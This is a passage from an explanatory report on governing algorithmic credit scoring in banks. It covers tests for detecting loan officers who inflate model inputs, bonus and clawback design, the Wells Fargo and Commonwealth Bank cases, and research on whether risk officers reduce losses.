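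In July 2024 the company introduced a kind of pay reform by explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, personal ties did less harm and soft information helped more, but trailing behind colleagues did as much harm as before.

A lender that removes its officers would therefore lose some useful knowledge, and it might not remove the bias. Officers at the European bank had no power to override the model, but they still changed its inputs. A lender that keeps its officers has to have someone check what they enter.

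### Tests a risk officer can run

Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants and a cut-off of 620. Of these, 500 pass and 3% of them will default, which makes 15 defaults. Another 100 score between 600 and 619, and 8% of them would default if they got a loan. The officers lift all 100 over the line:

Default rate = (15 + 8) ÷ (500 + 100) = 23 ÷ 600 = 3.8%

A rise in the default rate from 3% to 3.8% could be mistaken for the effect of a slightly weaker economy, but the lifted loans lose money. If a repaid loan earns the lender $400 and a default costs it $5,000, the average loan in the original group makes $238 and the average lifted loan loses $32. At a bonus of $50 a loan, the officers gain $5,000 from lifting the 100 applications, while the lender loses $3,200 on those loans and also pays the bonuses.

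**Bunching.** If 100 of the original 500 applications scored between 620 and 639, that band now holds 200 and the band below it holds none. With honest inputs, the number of applications rarely changes so abruptly between neighbouring bands. The test needs the final scores. At the European bank, the first ratings did not bunch at the cut-off, presumably because officers had no reason to improve a figure before seeing it fail. If officers learn that the bank logs every attempt, they may work out beforehand which entries will pass, and then the first scores will bunch too.

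**Repeated submissions.** A risk officer can count the attempts at each application and compare the counts for applications that first scored just below the cut-off with the counts for those that first scored just above it. This is impossible if the system overwrites earlier attempts. The log should also record which entries changed and how much time passed between attempts.

**Differences between officers.** Totals for the whole lender can hide a few officers who lift applications into the upper band. If only one officer in ten does this, the two bands hold 110 and 90 applications, a gap that chance could easily produce. That officer's own files would show 20 applications in the upper band and none in the lower, where about ten in each would be normal. The odds of this happening by chance are about one in a million. Less extreme results need more care, because a test that wrongly flags 1%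 of honest officers would flag about 56 people at a bank with 5,634 of them. A flag should therefore lead to a review of files before anyone makes an accusation. The same count works for brokers.

A lender can compare default rates just above the cut-off between applicants who scored honestly and those whom officers lifted into that band. Suppose 6% of the honest group scoring between 620 and 639 default, against 8% of the lifted group. With 100 loans in each group, that is a difference of two defaults, which could easily be chance. The lender would need about 2,500 loans in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and it would have to wait a year or so for the defaults. The test can confirm a suspicion at a large lender, but it is too slow to give early warning.

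Each sign also has innocent causes:

| Sign | What could innocently produce it | What helps to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch above the cut-off | Customers borrow less in order to qualify, or a scorecard awards points in large steps | Whether the entries that changed were loan amounts or debts, and whether scores also bunch far from the cut-off |
| Repeated submissions | Typing errors, late documents, or customers comparing loan sizes | Whether a new document supports the change, and whether entries switch back and forth |
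| Officers differ | Some branches serve more self-employed customers, and some officers get the difficult files | Comparing officers in the same branch who have similar customers |
| More defaults just above the cut-off | Risk rises towards the cut-off anyway, or a local employer has closed | Comparing loans with the same final score that took one attempt and several |

A change of cut-off can also help identify the cause of bunching. If the lender moves its cut-off from 620 to 640 and the bunching moves with it, the scorecard's arithmetic cannot be the cause, though customers borrowing less to qualify still could be. Bonus dates can help too. Typing errors are unlikely to explain a rise in retries during the last week of the sales year, unless applications also rose and staff were rushed.

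The most direct test is to have someone with no stake in the sale enter the data again. Among the 600 approved loans in the example, officers lifted one in six, so a random sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If the risk officer samples only the band from 620 to 639, where half the loans are suspect, eight files are enough. The person re-entering the data should work from bank statements, tax returns and credit bureau records as well as the loan file, because the easiest way to improve an application is to leave out a debt, which may then appear nowhere in the file.

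## Setting pay and personal consequences

Re-entering an applicant's figures exposes false ones after staff have entered them, but a firm can also change the incentive to enter them. It can pay staff for something other than volume, and it can take money back from managers whose loans or tools turn out badly. Inquiries in Australia and the United States examined banks that had the power to cut pay in this way, but whose boards made little use of it at senior level until a scandal became public.

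### Bonuses for sales and profit

Banks paid front-line staff partly on sales because sales are easy to count. The Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry objected that this ignored how employees made those sales. Matthew Comyn, Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, testified that variable pay encouraged "discretionary effort" that a fixed salary would not. Commissioner Hayne called the phrase a euphemism for selling the bank's products.

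Hayne thought nobody had found an ideal pay system, so he proposed neither a ban on bonuses nor a fixed split between salary and variable pay. He wanted banks to adopt all the recommendations of Stephen Sedgwick's 2017 review of retail bank pay, which the banks' industry association had commissioned. Sedgwick recommended ending bonuses linked directly to sales and limiting financial measures to a third of any scorecard by 2020. He also warned that banks might relabel financial measures as "customer" measures. Hayne said every firm should review front-line pay at least once a year. He also recommended that borrowers, not lenders, pay mortgage brokers, but the government did not make that change.

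Executive pay had a similar bias. APRA found that long-term bonuses at most of the large firms it reviewed depended wholly on returns to investors. Pay at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, also took little account of risk. Hayne recommended that APRA limit the use of financial measures in long-term bonuses and require pay schemes to encourage good management of non-financial risk. Boards would have to check regularly whether the schemes did so. He also found that supervision had been weak. APRA had never acted against a firm for breaking the pay requirements it set in 2010.

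### ANZ's trial without individual sales targets

ANZ tested a different scheme before Sedgwick reported. For 15 months it replaced individual sales targets with customer measures in the incentive plans of one retail banking district. Customers reported greater satisfaction with their branches, and staff engagement was good. But sales fell, and the district did worse on sales than the average for ANZ's Australian branches. ANZ concluded that sales targets still had a role, as part of a scorecard covering the whole job.

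A trial of one district cannot show how much of the fall in sales came from the change in pay. The branches in a district share managers and a local economy, and a problem with either could have reduced sales in all of them. A bank with 40 districts could choose 20 at random for the new scheme and compare them with the other 20.

The reported results also don't cover misconduct or the quality of the sales. If the lost sales were of products customers did not need, the fall in sales was an improvement. A lender that runs such a trial alongside a scoring tool should re-enter a sample of files from both groups and compare the number of false entries. It should also track defaults for a year or two, since a drop in lending may cost less than it first appears.

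In a later pilot, ANZ replaced individual targets with team targets in 50 branches. Its chief executive, Shayne Elliott, testified that customers and staff preferred team targets and that business performance had not suffered. The branches still had financial targets, so the pilot tested sharing targets rather than removing them. Two other banks had gone further. Commonwealth Bank took financial measures out of its tellers' scorecards in 2017, and Bendigo and Adelaide Bank had dropped sales incentives for front-line staff more than ten years before the hearings. Leaders of both banks testified that performance or motivation had held up. This testimony is encouraging, but it comes from executives at a public inquiry into their industry.

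HRM's *What the Royal Commission report says about culture* suggested that ANZ's sales figures could lead banks to bring targets back once public attention had moved on. It quoted Andrew Linden and Warren Staples, lecturers at RMIT University, who expected Hayne's measures to weaken as people forgot the reasons for them. They predicted another royal commission in 10 to 15 years.

### Pay cuts at Commonwealth Bank

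In 2015 Commonwealth Bank began to rate everyone eligible for an annual bonus on how well they managed risk. By 2017 this covered 24,185 people, or 47% of employees. An employee rated "not met" lost the year's bonus. For an employee rated "partially met", the manager could decide whether to cut the bonus. Laker and colleagues asked the bank how managers had used these ratings and found no sign that the board had ever requested figures on this.

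| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who lost some or all of their bonus over risk | 281 | 1,027 |
| Staff rated "partially met" who lost nothing | 457 | 382 |
| Share of all "partially met" staff who lost nothing | 62% | 27% |

Of the 281 cuts in the first year, 207 were 10% or less. No general manager or more senior employee with a "partially met" rating received a cut that year, although internal auditors and APRA were reporting weak controls. The panel concluded that pay had "little sting" for senior managers when risk or customer outcomes were poor. More than 90% of staff surveyed said their objectives encouraged them to manage risk well, but only about half agreed that the bank penalised people for unacceptable risks that led to a sale.

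The ratings generally began with the employee's own assessment, and the board gave managers little guidance on how much to cut pay. Executives told the panel that they were reluctant to reduce pay without evidence of deliberate wrongdoing, because staff were "of good intent". That reasoning would excuse almost any error in an algorithmic tool, since hardly anyone who builds or approves a tool wants it to fail. Pay cuts for such errors therefore have to depend on whether the person carried out the required checks.

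The board was no stricter with its own executives. In 2016 the chief risk officer advised it that no risk issue justified changing the bonus of the chief executive or anyone else on the executive team. The board already knew about several of the problems that later led to APRA's inquiry, but it cut only one executive's variable pay, by 5%. Hayne found only seven such cuts between 2011 and 2016, and the stated reason each time was damage to the bank's reputation.

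In early August 2017, the board's pay committee planned to cut all executives' annual bonuses by 10%, with further cuts of 10 to 25% for particular failures. The chief executive would still have received a bonus worth about 85% of salary. Then AUSTRAC announced its legal action over money laundering, and the board reduced the bonuses to zero. The panel found that, even before the announcement, the committee had enough information about the weak controls to make larger cuts.

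Shareholders also resisted change. In 2016 the bank proposed that a quarter of executives' long-term bonuses should depend on diversity, sustainability and culture. More than half of the votes went against the pay report. Investors complained that the measure was vague and left too much to the board's discretion, and that annual bonuses did not reflect risk failures. The bank dropped the proposal and raised the weight of financial measures in the chief executive's annual bonus from 40% to 60%. In 2017 more than 92% of votes supported the new report. A board that wants to reward careful use of a scoring tool may therefore need a measure that outsiders can check, such as the share of sampled files with unsupported income figures.

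### Deferral, malus and clawback

Deferral means paying part of a bonus later. Malus cancels deferred pay before the employee receives it, and clawback recovers pay the employee has already received. All three give a firm time to discover a problem while it can still withhold or recover pay from the person responsible.

Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 100,000 and the firm defers 60% of it. Misconduct has a 40% chance of coming to light before the deferred part is due, and the firm would then cancel all of that part:

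Expected loss = 100,000 × 60% × 40% = 24,000

Whether this deters the manager depends on the gain from misconduct. If honest work would have earned a bonus of 60,000, the misconduct adds 40,000 and costs 24,000 on average, leaving the manager with an average net gain of 16,000, ignoring the risk of dismissal. The chance of discovery would have to reach two-thirds to remove that gain. If the firm could take back the whole 100,000, a 40% chance would remove it.

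Errors in algorithmic tools can take years to emerge, which further weakens deferral. A 16% chance of discovery each year gives about a 40% chance over three years. But if a modelling team launches a scorecard that handles inflated incomes badly, two years may pass before enough borrowers default to reveal the fault. The table applies the same yearly chance only after those two years.

| When the error can first be noticed | Deferral | Chance of discovery before payment | Expected loss |
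|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 years | 41% | About 24,400 |
| After 2 years | 2 years | 0% | 0 |
| After 2 years | 3 years | 16% | 9,600 |
| After 2 years | 6 years | 50% | About 30,100 |

From 2017, Commonwealth Bank deferred half of each top executive's annual bonus and paid it in two instalments, one and two years later. An executive whose error stayed hidden for two years would have lost none of that bonus. Laker and colleagues noted that some other countries had deferral periods of up to seven years. Wrong rejections may stay hidden even for that long unless the firm regularly re-checks a sample of rejected files.

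The calculation also assumes that the board cancels the full amount. At Commonwealth Bank in 2015/16, 38% of staff rated "partially met" had their bonuses cut, most of them by 10% or less. If the manager in the example faced a 38% chance of a 10% cut after discovery, the expected loss would fall from 24,000 to about 900. The bank's cuts came from the current year's bonus. The panel found no record that the pay committee had considered cancelling deferred pay over events such as the money-laundering failures.

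Clawback lets a firm recover pay if misconduct is discovered after the money has been paid out, but Australian banks very rarely provided for it. Hayne found that in many of his case studies the misconduct emerged only after some or all of the responsible executives had left and received their deferred pay. He recommended that APRA require firms to be able to claw back pay. Commonwealth Bank told the panel that clawback would be hard to put into practice, and the panel knew of only a handful of successful cases abroad.

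### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, gave its branch staff goals for the number of products they sold, such as accounts and credit cards. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, found that senior managers expected only half of the regions to meet their sales plans. Daily reports ranked managers against one another, and some senior bankers called subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. Some employees opened accounts without customers' consent, forged signatures or moved money into new accounts to make them look used. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016.

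The employees under investigation blamed sales pressure much more often than bonuses. Many feared losing their jobs if they missed their goals. According to the directors' report, this explanation might be self-serving, but other evidence supported it. A bank that abolishes bonuses but still threatens employees who miss sales targets will therefore leave much of the motive for misconduct in place.

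Staff also falsified measures of quality. At one time a new account had to contain $100 before the banker received credit for it, so some bankers put the money in themselves. Others entered false phone numbers to stop the bank from surveying customers who might complain, and one branch removed at least 192 numbers. Customer measures like those in ANZ's trial carry the same risk, as does any monitoring tool that relies on data from the people it monitors.

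Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's own risk officer, reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, who defended the sales goals. Russ Anderson had only a secondary reporting line to risk executives outside the business. The directors found that she had helped improve the detection of misconduct but had played down its extent. In 2015 she disputed figures on dismissals, and the bank then left them out of a report to the board's risk committee. Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer for the whole bank, could not order the retail bank to change and depended on her for information.

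Loughlin did have a say over pay. In his review of 2014, he considered it a "close call" whether sales misconduct should reduce bonuses in the retail bank, and advised the board's pay committee against a cut. He had learned the previous April that the retail bank had dismissed about 1,000 people for such misconduct in 2013. Commonwealth Bank's chief risk officer gave similar advice in 2016, and in both cases the board acted only after the problem had become a public scandal.

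Wells Fargo's board eventually cancelled, recovered or reduced more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay, after the bank settled with regulators and the city of Los Angeles in September 2016. John Stumpf, the chief executive, lost about $41 million in unpaid share awards and $28 million that the bank had already paid. Tolstedt lost about $66 million in share awards and options. Deferral made these cuts easier, because both still had large unpaid awards when the scandal broke. The directors were investigating their own board as well as management, so their fairly mild criticism of the board deserves some caution.

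The public penalties took much longer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought charges against Russ Anderson and two audit executives in January 2020. In January 2025, the OCC (2025) concluded that Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the incentive scheme or escalate known risks, and had given its examiners false or incomplete information. It concluded that the auditors had failed to plan work that would detect the misconduct. All three cases ended in settlements later that year:

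| Former position | Order in January 2025 | Final settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk officer of the retail bank | $10 million and a ban from banking | No fine and no ban, but a cease-and-desist order |
| Chief auditor | $7 million and a cease-and-desist order | $100,000 and a cease-and-desist order |
| Executive audit director | $1.5 million and a cease-and-desist order | $50,000 and a cease-and-desist order |

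The January amounts come from the OCC's announcement of its decisions. The OCC settled with the auditors in April, which ended their appeal. Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025) covered Russ Anderson's settlement in November, and the OCC lists the order against her. She may work at a bank again if she shows the order to its president or chief executive, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*.

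Russ Anderson denied the allegations and saw the result as a vindication, while the OCC maintained that its actions were justified. She settled shortly before a federal appeals court was due to hear her case, so no court ruled on the findings. American Banker noted that court decisions and government policy had made the future of regulators' in-house tribunals uncertain.

Eight other executives, including Stumpf and Loughlin, had paid the OCC a total of about $43 million, less than a quarter of what the board took from senior leaders' pay. The last case closed nine years after the scandal broke. For an executive deciding in 2014 whether to oppose the sales goals, the bank's power over pay was a larger and quicker threat than the OCC, if the board could be expected to use it. Branch staff had less protection than executives. Between 2011 and 2015, no one more than two levels above a branch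 manager lost a job after an investigation of sales misconduct. A firm can shift blame downwards in the same way by punishing the reviewer who accepted a tool's bad recommendation and sparing the executive who set the reviewer's quota.

### Personal accountability in Australia and Britain

Australia and Britain both have laws that hold named executives responsible for parts of a financial firm. Australia's first, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, applied to large banks from July 2018, and Hayne recommended extending it. Its successor, the Financial Accountability Regime, has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms must register their senior executives with the regulators, and those executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law, including consumer credit law. Firms generally have to defer at least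 40% of each executive's variable pay for four years and reduce it if the executive fails in these duties. Regulators can disqualify an executive, but the law sets no direct fine for an individual who breaches the duties.

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve senior managers before appointment, and can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier during a failed computer migration. In July 2025 the government proposed lightening the regime, including its rules for staff below senior manager.

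Neither regime requires a firm to name an executive for each algorithmic tool. Executives are responsible for business areas and functions, and therefore for the tools used in them. At the invented bank, the head of consumer lending would answer for the lending decisions, the chief information officer for the computer system and the chief risk officer for risk controls. If the scorecard approves loans on false incomes, each of the three can argue that the fault lay in another's area. The head of the modelling team would probably be too junior to count as a senior executive. Britain created a category of certified staff for people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, but has no equivalent for credit scoring.

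Laker and colleagues proposed principles for Commonwealth Bank that would settle most of this dispute. Under the principles, the executive in charge of a business is accountable for its products from end to end, including the systems, tools and controls behind them. Moving work to another department or having the second or third line check it does not reduce that accountability. The head of consumer lending would therefore answer for the scorecard even if another team had built it or a supplier had sold it. The bank could add the cut-off, the referral rules and the monitoring of results to that executive's written responsibilities.

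### The risk of defensive paperwork

An executive who may have to prove years later that they took reasonable steps has a reason to collect evidence. The head of consumer lending might ask for a 40-page validation report and five signatures before each change to the scorecard, all of which can be produced without anyone opening an applicant's bank statements. Staff at Commonwealth Bank already described a "tick-box approach" to risk, and many thought the bank cared more about the process than the outcome. But the bank had rarely punished its executives, so fear of punishment does not explain the habit there.

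Fear of scrutiny can also lead people to write less down. When Wells Fargo's central risk staff wanted a presentation to cover the current state of sales misconduct, Russ Anderson preferred to discuss it orally because regulators would review the document. Wayne Byres, then APRA's chairman, similarly worried that if boards had to publish their reasons for cutting an executive's pay, they might avoid cuts that would reveal problems nobody outside the firm knew about.

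Supporters of personal liability can reply that its effect depends on what counts as proof that an executive did the work. An executive can sign a form without doing any, but would find it harder to produce a list of launches they delayed, loans that reviewers corrected and complaints that led to a change in the cut-off. It also matters whether executives get credit for raising problems. When Wells Fargo's board dismissed four retail bank executives in February 2017, it gave different treatment to leaders who had made good-faith efforts to challenge the sales goals.

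People can also be more willing to object when they expect to answer for a decision later. In 2015 a regional leader at Wells Fargo urged colleagues to keep opposing goals that rewarded selling second checking accounts to existing customers, because "one day we will be asked why". Regional leaders had been making that argument since at least 2012. They had no authority over the sales plan, and second accounts continued to count toward the goals until the bank abolished product sales goals in 2016.

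## Giving risk and compliance officers independence and authority

A risk officer can argue for years without the authority to change anything, as the regional leaders at Wells Fargo did. Suppose the chief risk officer at the invented bank wants to raise the cut-off from 620 to 640 because too many borrowers just above 620 are defaulting. The head of consumer lending objects that the bank would lose a tenth of its loans. The outcome may depend less on the default figures than on the officer's standing, including whether the officer can block the lower cut-off without losing the job.

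Laker and colleagues described a muted "voice of risk" at Commonwealth Bank, particularly on non-financial risks. People at the bank saw risk management as a low-priority "administrative task". In 2015 APRA reviewed how the bank managed operational risk and saw no evidence of strong challenge from second-line staff. The bank had never suffered a large loss from these risks, which made warnings about them easier to discount.

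### Reporting lines

A risk officer who works inside the lending business may hear about a new broker or a planned change to the scorecard months before head office does, but also depends on the lenders' goodwill. An officer at head office can object more freely but usually knows less.

Commonwealth Bank wanted its risk officers to be independent but also to understand the business and take part in its committees. Each business unit had its own chief risk officer, who reported mainly to the group's chief risk officer and had a second, "dotted" reporting line to the unit's executive. Laker and colleagues did not ask the bank to abolish the second line, but said it must not interfere with the officers' independence. They cited 2015 principles from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. The principles allow risk managers to work closely with business units if they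 remain sufficiently independent of them.

An organisation chart cannot show whether a risk officer is independent of the business unit they oversee. If the unit's executive has a large say in the officer's bonus, that executive may have more influence over the officer than the group's chief risk officer does, even if the chart shows the executive as only a secondary reporting line. At Wells Fargo, the retail bank's risk officer reported first to the head of the business, so there was little doubt about who had more influence. A bank can keep most of the benefit of having risk officers work closely with the business by letting the unit's executive comment on the officer's work while the group's chief risk officer alone decides on pay, promotion and dismissal.

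Risk staff who work closely with a business can also end up doing its work. This happened in home lending at Commonwealth Bank, and a wider review in late 2017 and early 2018 found similar problems in other units. The risk function had chosen to lead the bank's investment in systems for managing country risk, although it neither owned the systems nor stood to benefit most from them. When the bank moved such work back to the business, the retail bank's risk team became much smaller, which showed that the risk department's headcount had overstated how many people were checking the business.

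The bank also let each unit adapt the three lines to its own needs and kept poor records of how each version worked. Laker and colleagues warned that this could leave gaps where a product or process crossed several units. A scorecard that one unit builds and two others use could fall into such a gap, because each unit may assume that another's risk staff are checking it.

### Rank, pay and access to the board

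A senior officer hears of plans earlier and is harder to ignore. For years Commonwealth Bank treated compliance as a part of operational risk. It didn't raise the head of compliance to the same level as the head of operational risk until December 2016, when both began reporting to the group's chief risk officer. Laker and colleagues recommended also giving the head of compliance a seat on the executive committee, a new committee for non-financial risk, or both. Several banks abroad had already put their heads of compliance on the executive committee.

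The bank's committees reflected its priorities. One met weekly to oversee credit risk, and another met monthly to oversee market, liquidity and funding risks. No executive committee oversaw operational or compliance risks, which the business units' risk committees dealt with separately. The chief executive received a monthly update.

Sitting on a committee gives risk officers little authority if the committee cannot make decisions. Commonwealth Bank's executive committee only advised the chief executive, and its members were reluctant to raise concerns about one another's areas. A risk review noted problems with the bank's credit card insurance in 2013, and internal auditors identified mis-selling in 2015. The executives disagreed about the product and the committee had no power to settle the disagreement, so the bank did not announce that it would withdraw the product until March 2018.

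High rank can also weaken a risk officer's independence, because an officer who meets with the other executives every week takes part in their decisions and may come to share their outlook. High pay helps a bank hire people who can stand up to the head of lending, but a bonus that depends on profit gives them the same reason as the head of lending to keep the approval cut-off low.

Direct access to the board lets an officer give it warnings that executives dislike. Laker and colleagues wanted the head of compliance to have this access, and cited earlier Basel guidance that a board might meet this person at least once a year. The benefit depends on what the officer reports. The previous chief risk officer's reports to the board's risk committee focused on past operational losses and progress in fixing incidents that had cost more than A$5 million. A scoring tool that wrongly rejected thousands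 of good customers would not have appeared in such a report, because it would have caused no recorded loss. Executives may also share less information with an officer who often bypasses them.

### Budget and skills

Commonwealth Bank admitted that its operational risk and compliance functions had too few staff, and that the shortage was much worse in compliance. APRA had told it in 2015 to review the skills of its second-line staff. The bank was still recruiting in 2018 and expected to continue until 2019.

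Early in 2018, the bank's risk database held about 6,000 risks, 9,000 incidents and 3,000 control weaknesses. Staff had limited means of analysing these records, so they struggled to spot problems that affected several units. The bank did not use the database to link legal obligations to the controls meant to meet them, so compliance staff had to check those links by hand.

At the end of 2017, the bank rated almost 12% of its key controls for high risks as marginal or unsatisfactory, above its own 10% threshold for concern. For controls on security and system resilience, the figure was above 20%. One person told the panel that people at the bank assumed the controls were satisfactory because losses had been low.

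More money would not have solved all of this, because the functions spent much of their effort on procedure. The guide to managing operational risk was 119 pages long. Until August 2017, the bank's statement of how much risk it would accept had only five measures for operational and compliance risk, two of which tracked how quickly staff recorded incidents and reported breaches to regulators.

The skills of a risk function's staff affect how it can challenge decisions. Mikes found that some risk functions concentrate on measuring risk, while others distrust the numbers and offer executives expert opinion and alternative scenarios. A bank that relies on scoring tools needs both kinds of expertise. For example, a statistician can find that defaults are rising among borrowers who scored just above the cut-off, and a former lender may know that a new group of brokers is the likely cause.

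### Sign-off and veto

If a risk officer can only advise, the head of lending can launch a new scorecard while the two are still arguing about it. Requiring the officer's signature delays the launch until the officer agrees.

Commonwealth Bank required second-line sign-off for new products and for each unit's assessment of its own risks and controls. It had a separate process for assessing other changes, including those to processes, systems and suppliers. That process did not require second-line sign-off, even for changes that materially altered the bank's risks, except for mergers and acquisitions. Many important changes to an algorithmic tool belong in this second group, because a lender can lower the cut-off, add a source of data or switch suppliers without launching a new product.

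Laker and colleagues accepted that second-line staff could not approve every change, and recommended oversight in proportion to the risk. Suppose a bank makes 300 changes a year to its tools and a proper review takes five working days. Reviewing them all would take 1,500 working days a year, or about seven full-time staff. If only 60 could materially affect who gets a loan, reviewing those would take 300 days, which two people could manage. As with referral rules, someone outside the business has to help decide which changes belong in that group.

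Sign-off also makes the officer partly responsible. An officer who has approved a scorecard may be slow to admit it was a mistake, and business managers may assume the signature ends their own duty to check. Officers who fear being blamed for delays may sign too easily. One remedy is to let the business appeal against a refusal to the chief executive or a board committee, with both sides giving written reasons. The officer can then refuse without having the last word, and the bank has a record of who overruled whom. Commonwealth Bank started a register of important challenges by second-line staff, which it had not previously documented in one place.

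### Protection from dismissal

Laker and colleagues recommended that Commonwealth Bank's board risk committee approve the appointment and removal of the head of compliance. An executive who wants to remove the officer for raising an objection then has to justify it to directors. The rule also makes it slower to replace an incompetent officer, and it does not prevent subtler retaliation, such as cutting the officer's budget or excluding them from meetings.

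It also protects only one person. In the panel's staff survey, about 95% of executive general managers were confident they would be protected if they reported misconduct or other risk issues through a confidential channel, compared with 68% of middle managers. Yet the panel looked at some individual whistleblower cases and found that the bank had followed its policy in each. Staff confidence in reporting matters for algorithmic tools because the people who see false incomes on application forms are usually clerks and credit officers.

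### Similar weaknesses at other Australian firms

After the inquiry, APRA reviewed other financial firms' assessments of their own governance, accountability and culture. It concluded that the weaknesses were "not unique to CBA" (Taylor, 2019, *APRA says CBA was no outlier on governance risk*). Firms said they needed to manage non-financial risk better and that it was not always clear who was accountable. Some of the weaknesses were well known inside the firms and had lasted for years. APRA planned to write to the boards of 36 institutions about their assessments.

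The firms generally denied that they were complacent, insular or too collegial, the traits the panel had blamed at Commonwealth Bank. Their admissions are more convincing than their denials, since a firm gains little by inventing a weakness to report to its supervisor. But self-assessments cannot show how serious the problems were at each firm or whether they led to losses.

### Whether stronger risk officers reduce losses

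Comparing banks with and without powerful risk officers can easily mislead. Suppose there are 200 banks, half of them cautious and half aggressive. In a crisis, the cautious banks lose 2% of their assets and the aggressive ones lose 6%, however powerful their risk officers are. If 80 of the cautious banks and 20 of the aggressive ones have powerful officers, the banks with powerful officers lose 2.8% on average and the rest lose 5.2%. Powerful officers seem to cut losses by nearly half, but the difference comes entirely from how cautious the banks are.

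Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to deal with this problem in a study of 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From public filings they built a yearly index of the strength of each group's risk function, with six components:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
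- whether that person was among the bank's five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They measured tail risk, the danger of very large losses, as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. That would reduce the mean fall from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. The larger effect came from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks.

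Banks with stronger risk functions in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this difference largely disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

A bank that becomes more cautious might also both cut its risks and promote its risk officer. To test this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted the strength of each bank's risk function from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. The link with lower tail risk remained. This method works only if the other banks' changes affected a bank's later risk solely through its own risk function. That assumption is open to doubt, because banks of similar size often share lines of business and face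 similar supervision. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result, but accepted that cause was hard to establish.

Their evidence on whether banks learn from losses is less encouraging. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. The banks that most need a strong risk officer may therefore be less likely than others to appoint one.

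The study offers little guidance on which change to make first. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, higher profits in the crisis were linked mainly to the officer's pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were linked mainly to board oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither was clearly linked to tail risk. The index did not include reporting lines or vetoes.

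*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that bank shares performed better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board. They also found that having a risk committee made no difference.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to approximate an experiment. The act required listed American banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. They compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it. Risk fell after the law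 passed, but these two requirements did not explain the fall.

The two American studies conflict less than they appear to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether a bank had a risk committee or a risk officer, but could not tell whether the officer had relevant experience or reported to the chief executive and the risk committee. Ellul and Yerramilli measured rank, pay and the board's activity. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer under their broad definition, so the remaining differences were in the other measures. A bank that is legally required to appoint a risk officer can still ignore that officer. Timing may also matter, because Ellul and Yerramilli found their strongest effects on performance during the financial crisis, while the years after Dodd-Frank that Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied, 2011 to 2015, were much calmer. Their study also covered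 only 94 banks, some of them far from either threshold, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A sociological study suggests that risk officers can make matters worse. *The Hazards of Expert Control*, by Dobbin, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung (2017), linked the appointment of chief risk officers to greater use of new and complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The study covered 1995 to 2010, according to Balasubramanyan and colleagues. Dobbin and his co-authors propose two explanations. The first is that many risk officers aimed to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk and saw derivatives as a way to do it. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association release that they wanted to bring risk up to the edge of the allowed limits because they thought a wide safety margin did not serve shareholders. The second is moral licensing,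 the tendency to feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible. Once a bank had appointed a chief risk officer, other managers may have become less careful.

Selection could also produce this pattern, because a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer first. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks that traded more derivatives. The outcomes also differ, since a bank can hold more derivatives without suffering larger losses. But the first explanation describes a real danger for a lender with a scoring tool. If the chief risk officer's objectives reward profit per unit of risk, the officer may be the one who proposes lowering the cut-off to 610.

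### Archegos at Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, then one of Switzerland's two largest banks, lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, failed. Its risk staff were formally independent of the business, and its models had been producing warnings for a year. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes how the risk staff responded to those warnings. A committee of directors oversaw the investigation, and its lawyers interviewed more than 80 current and former employees.

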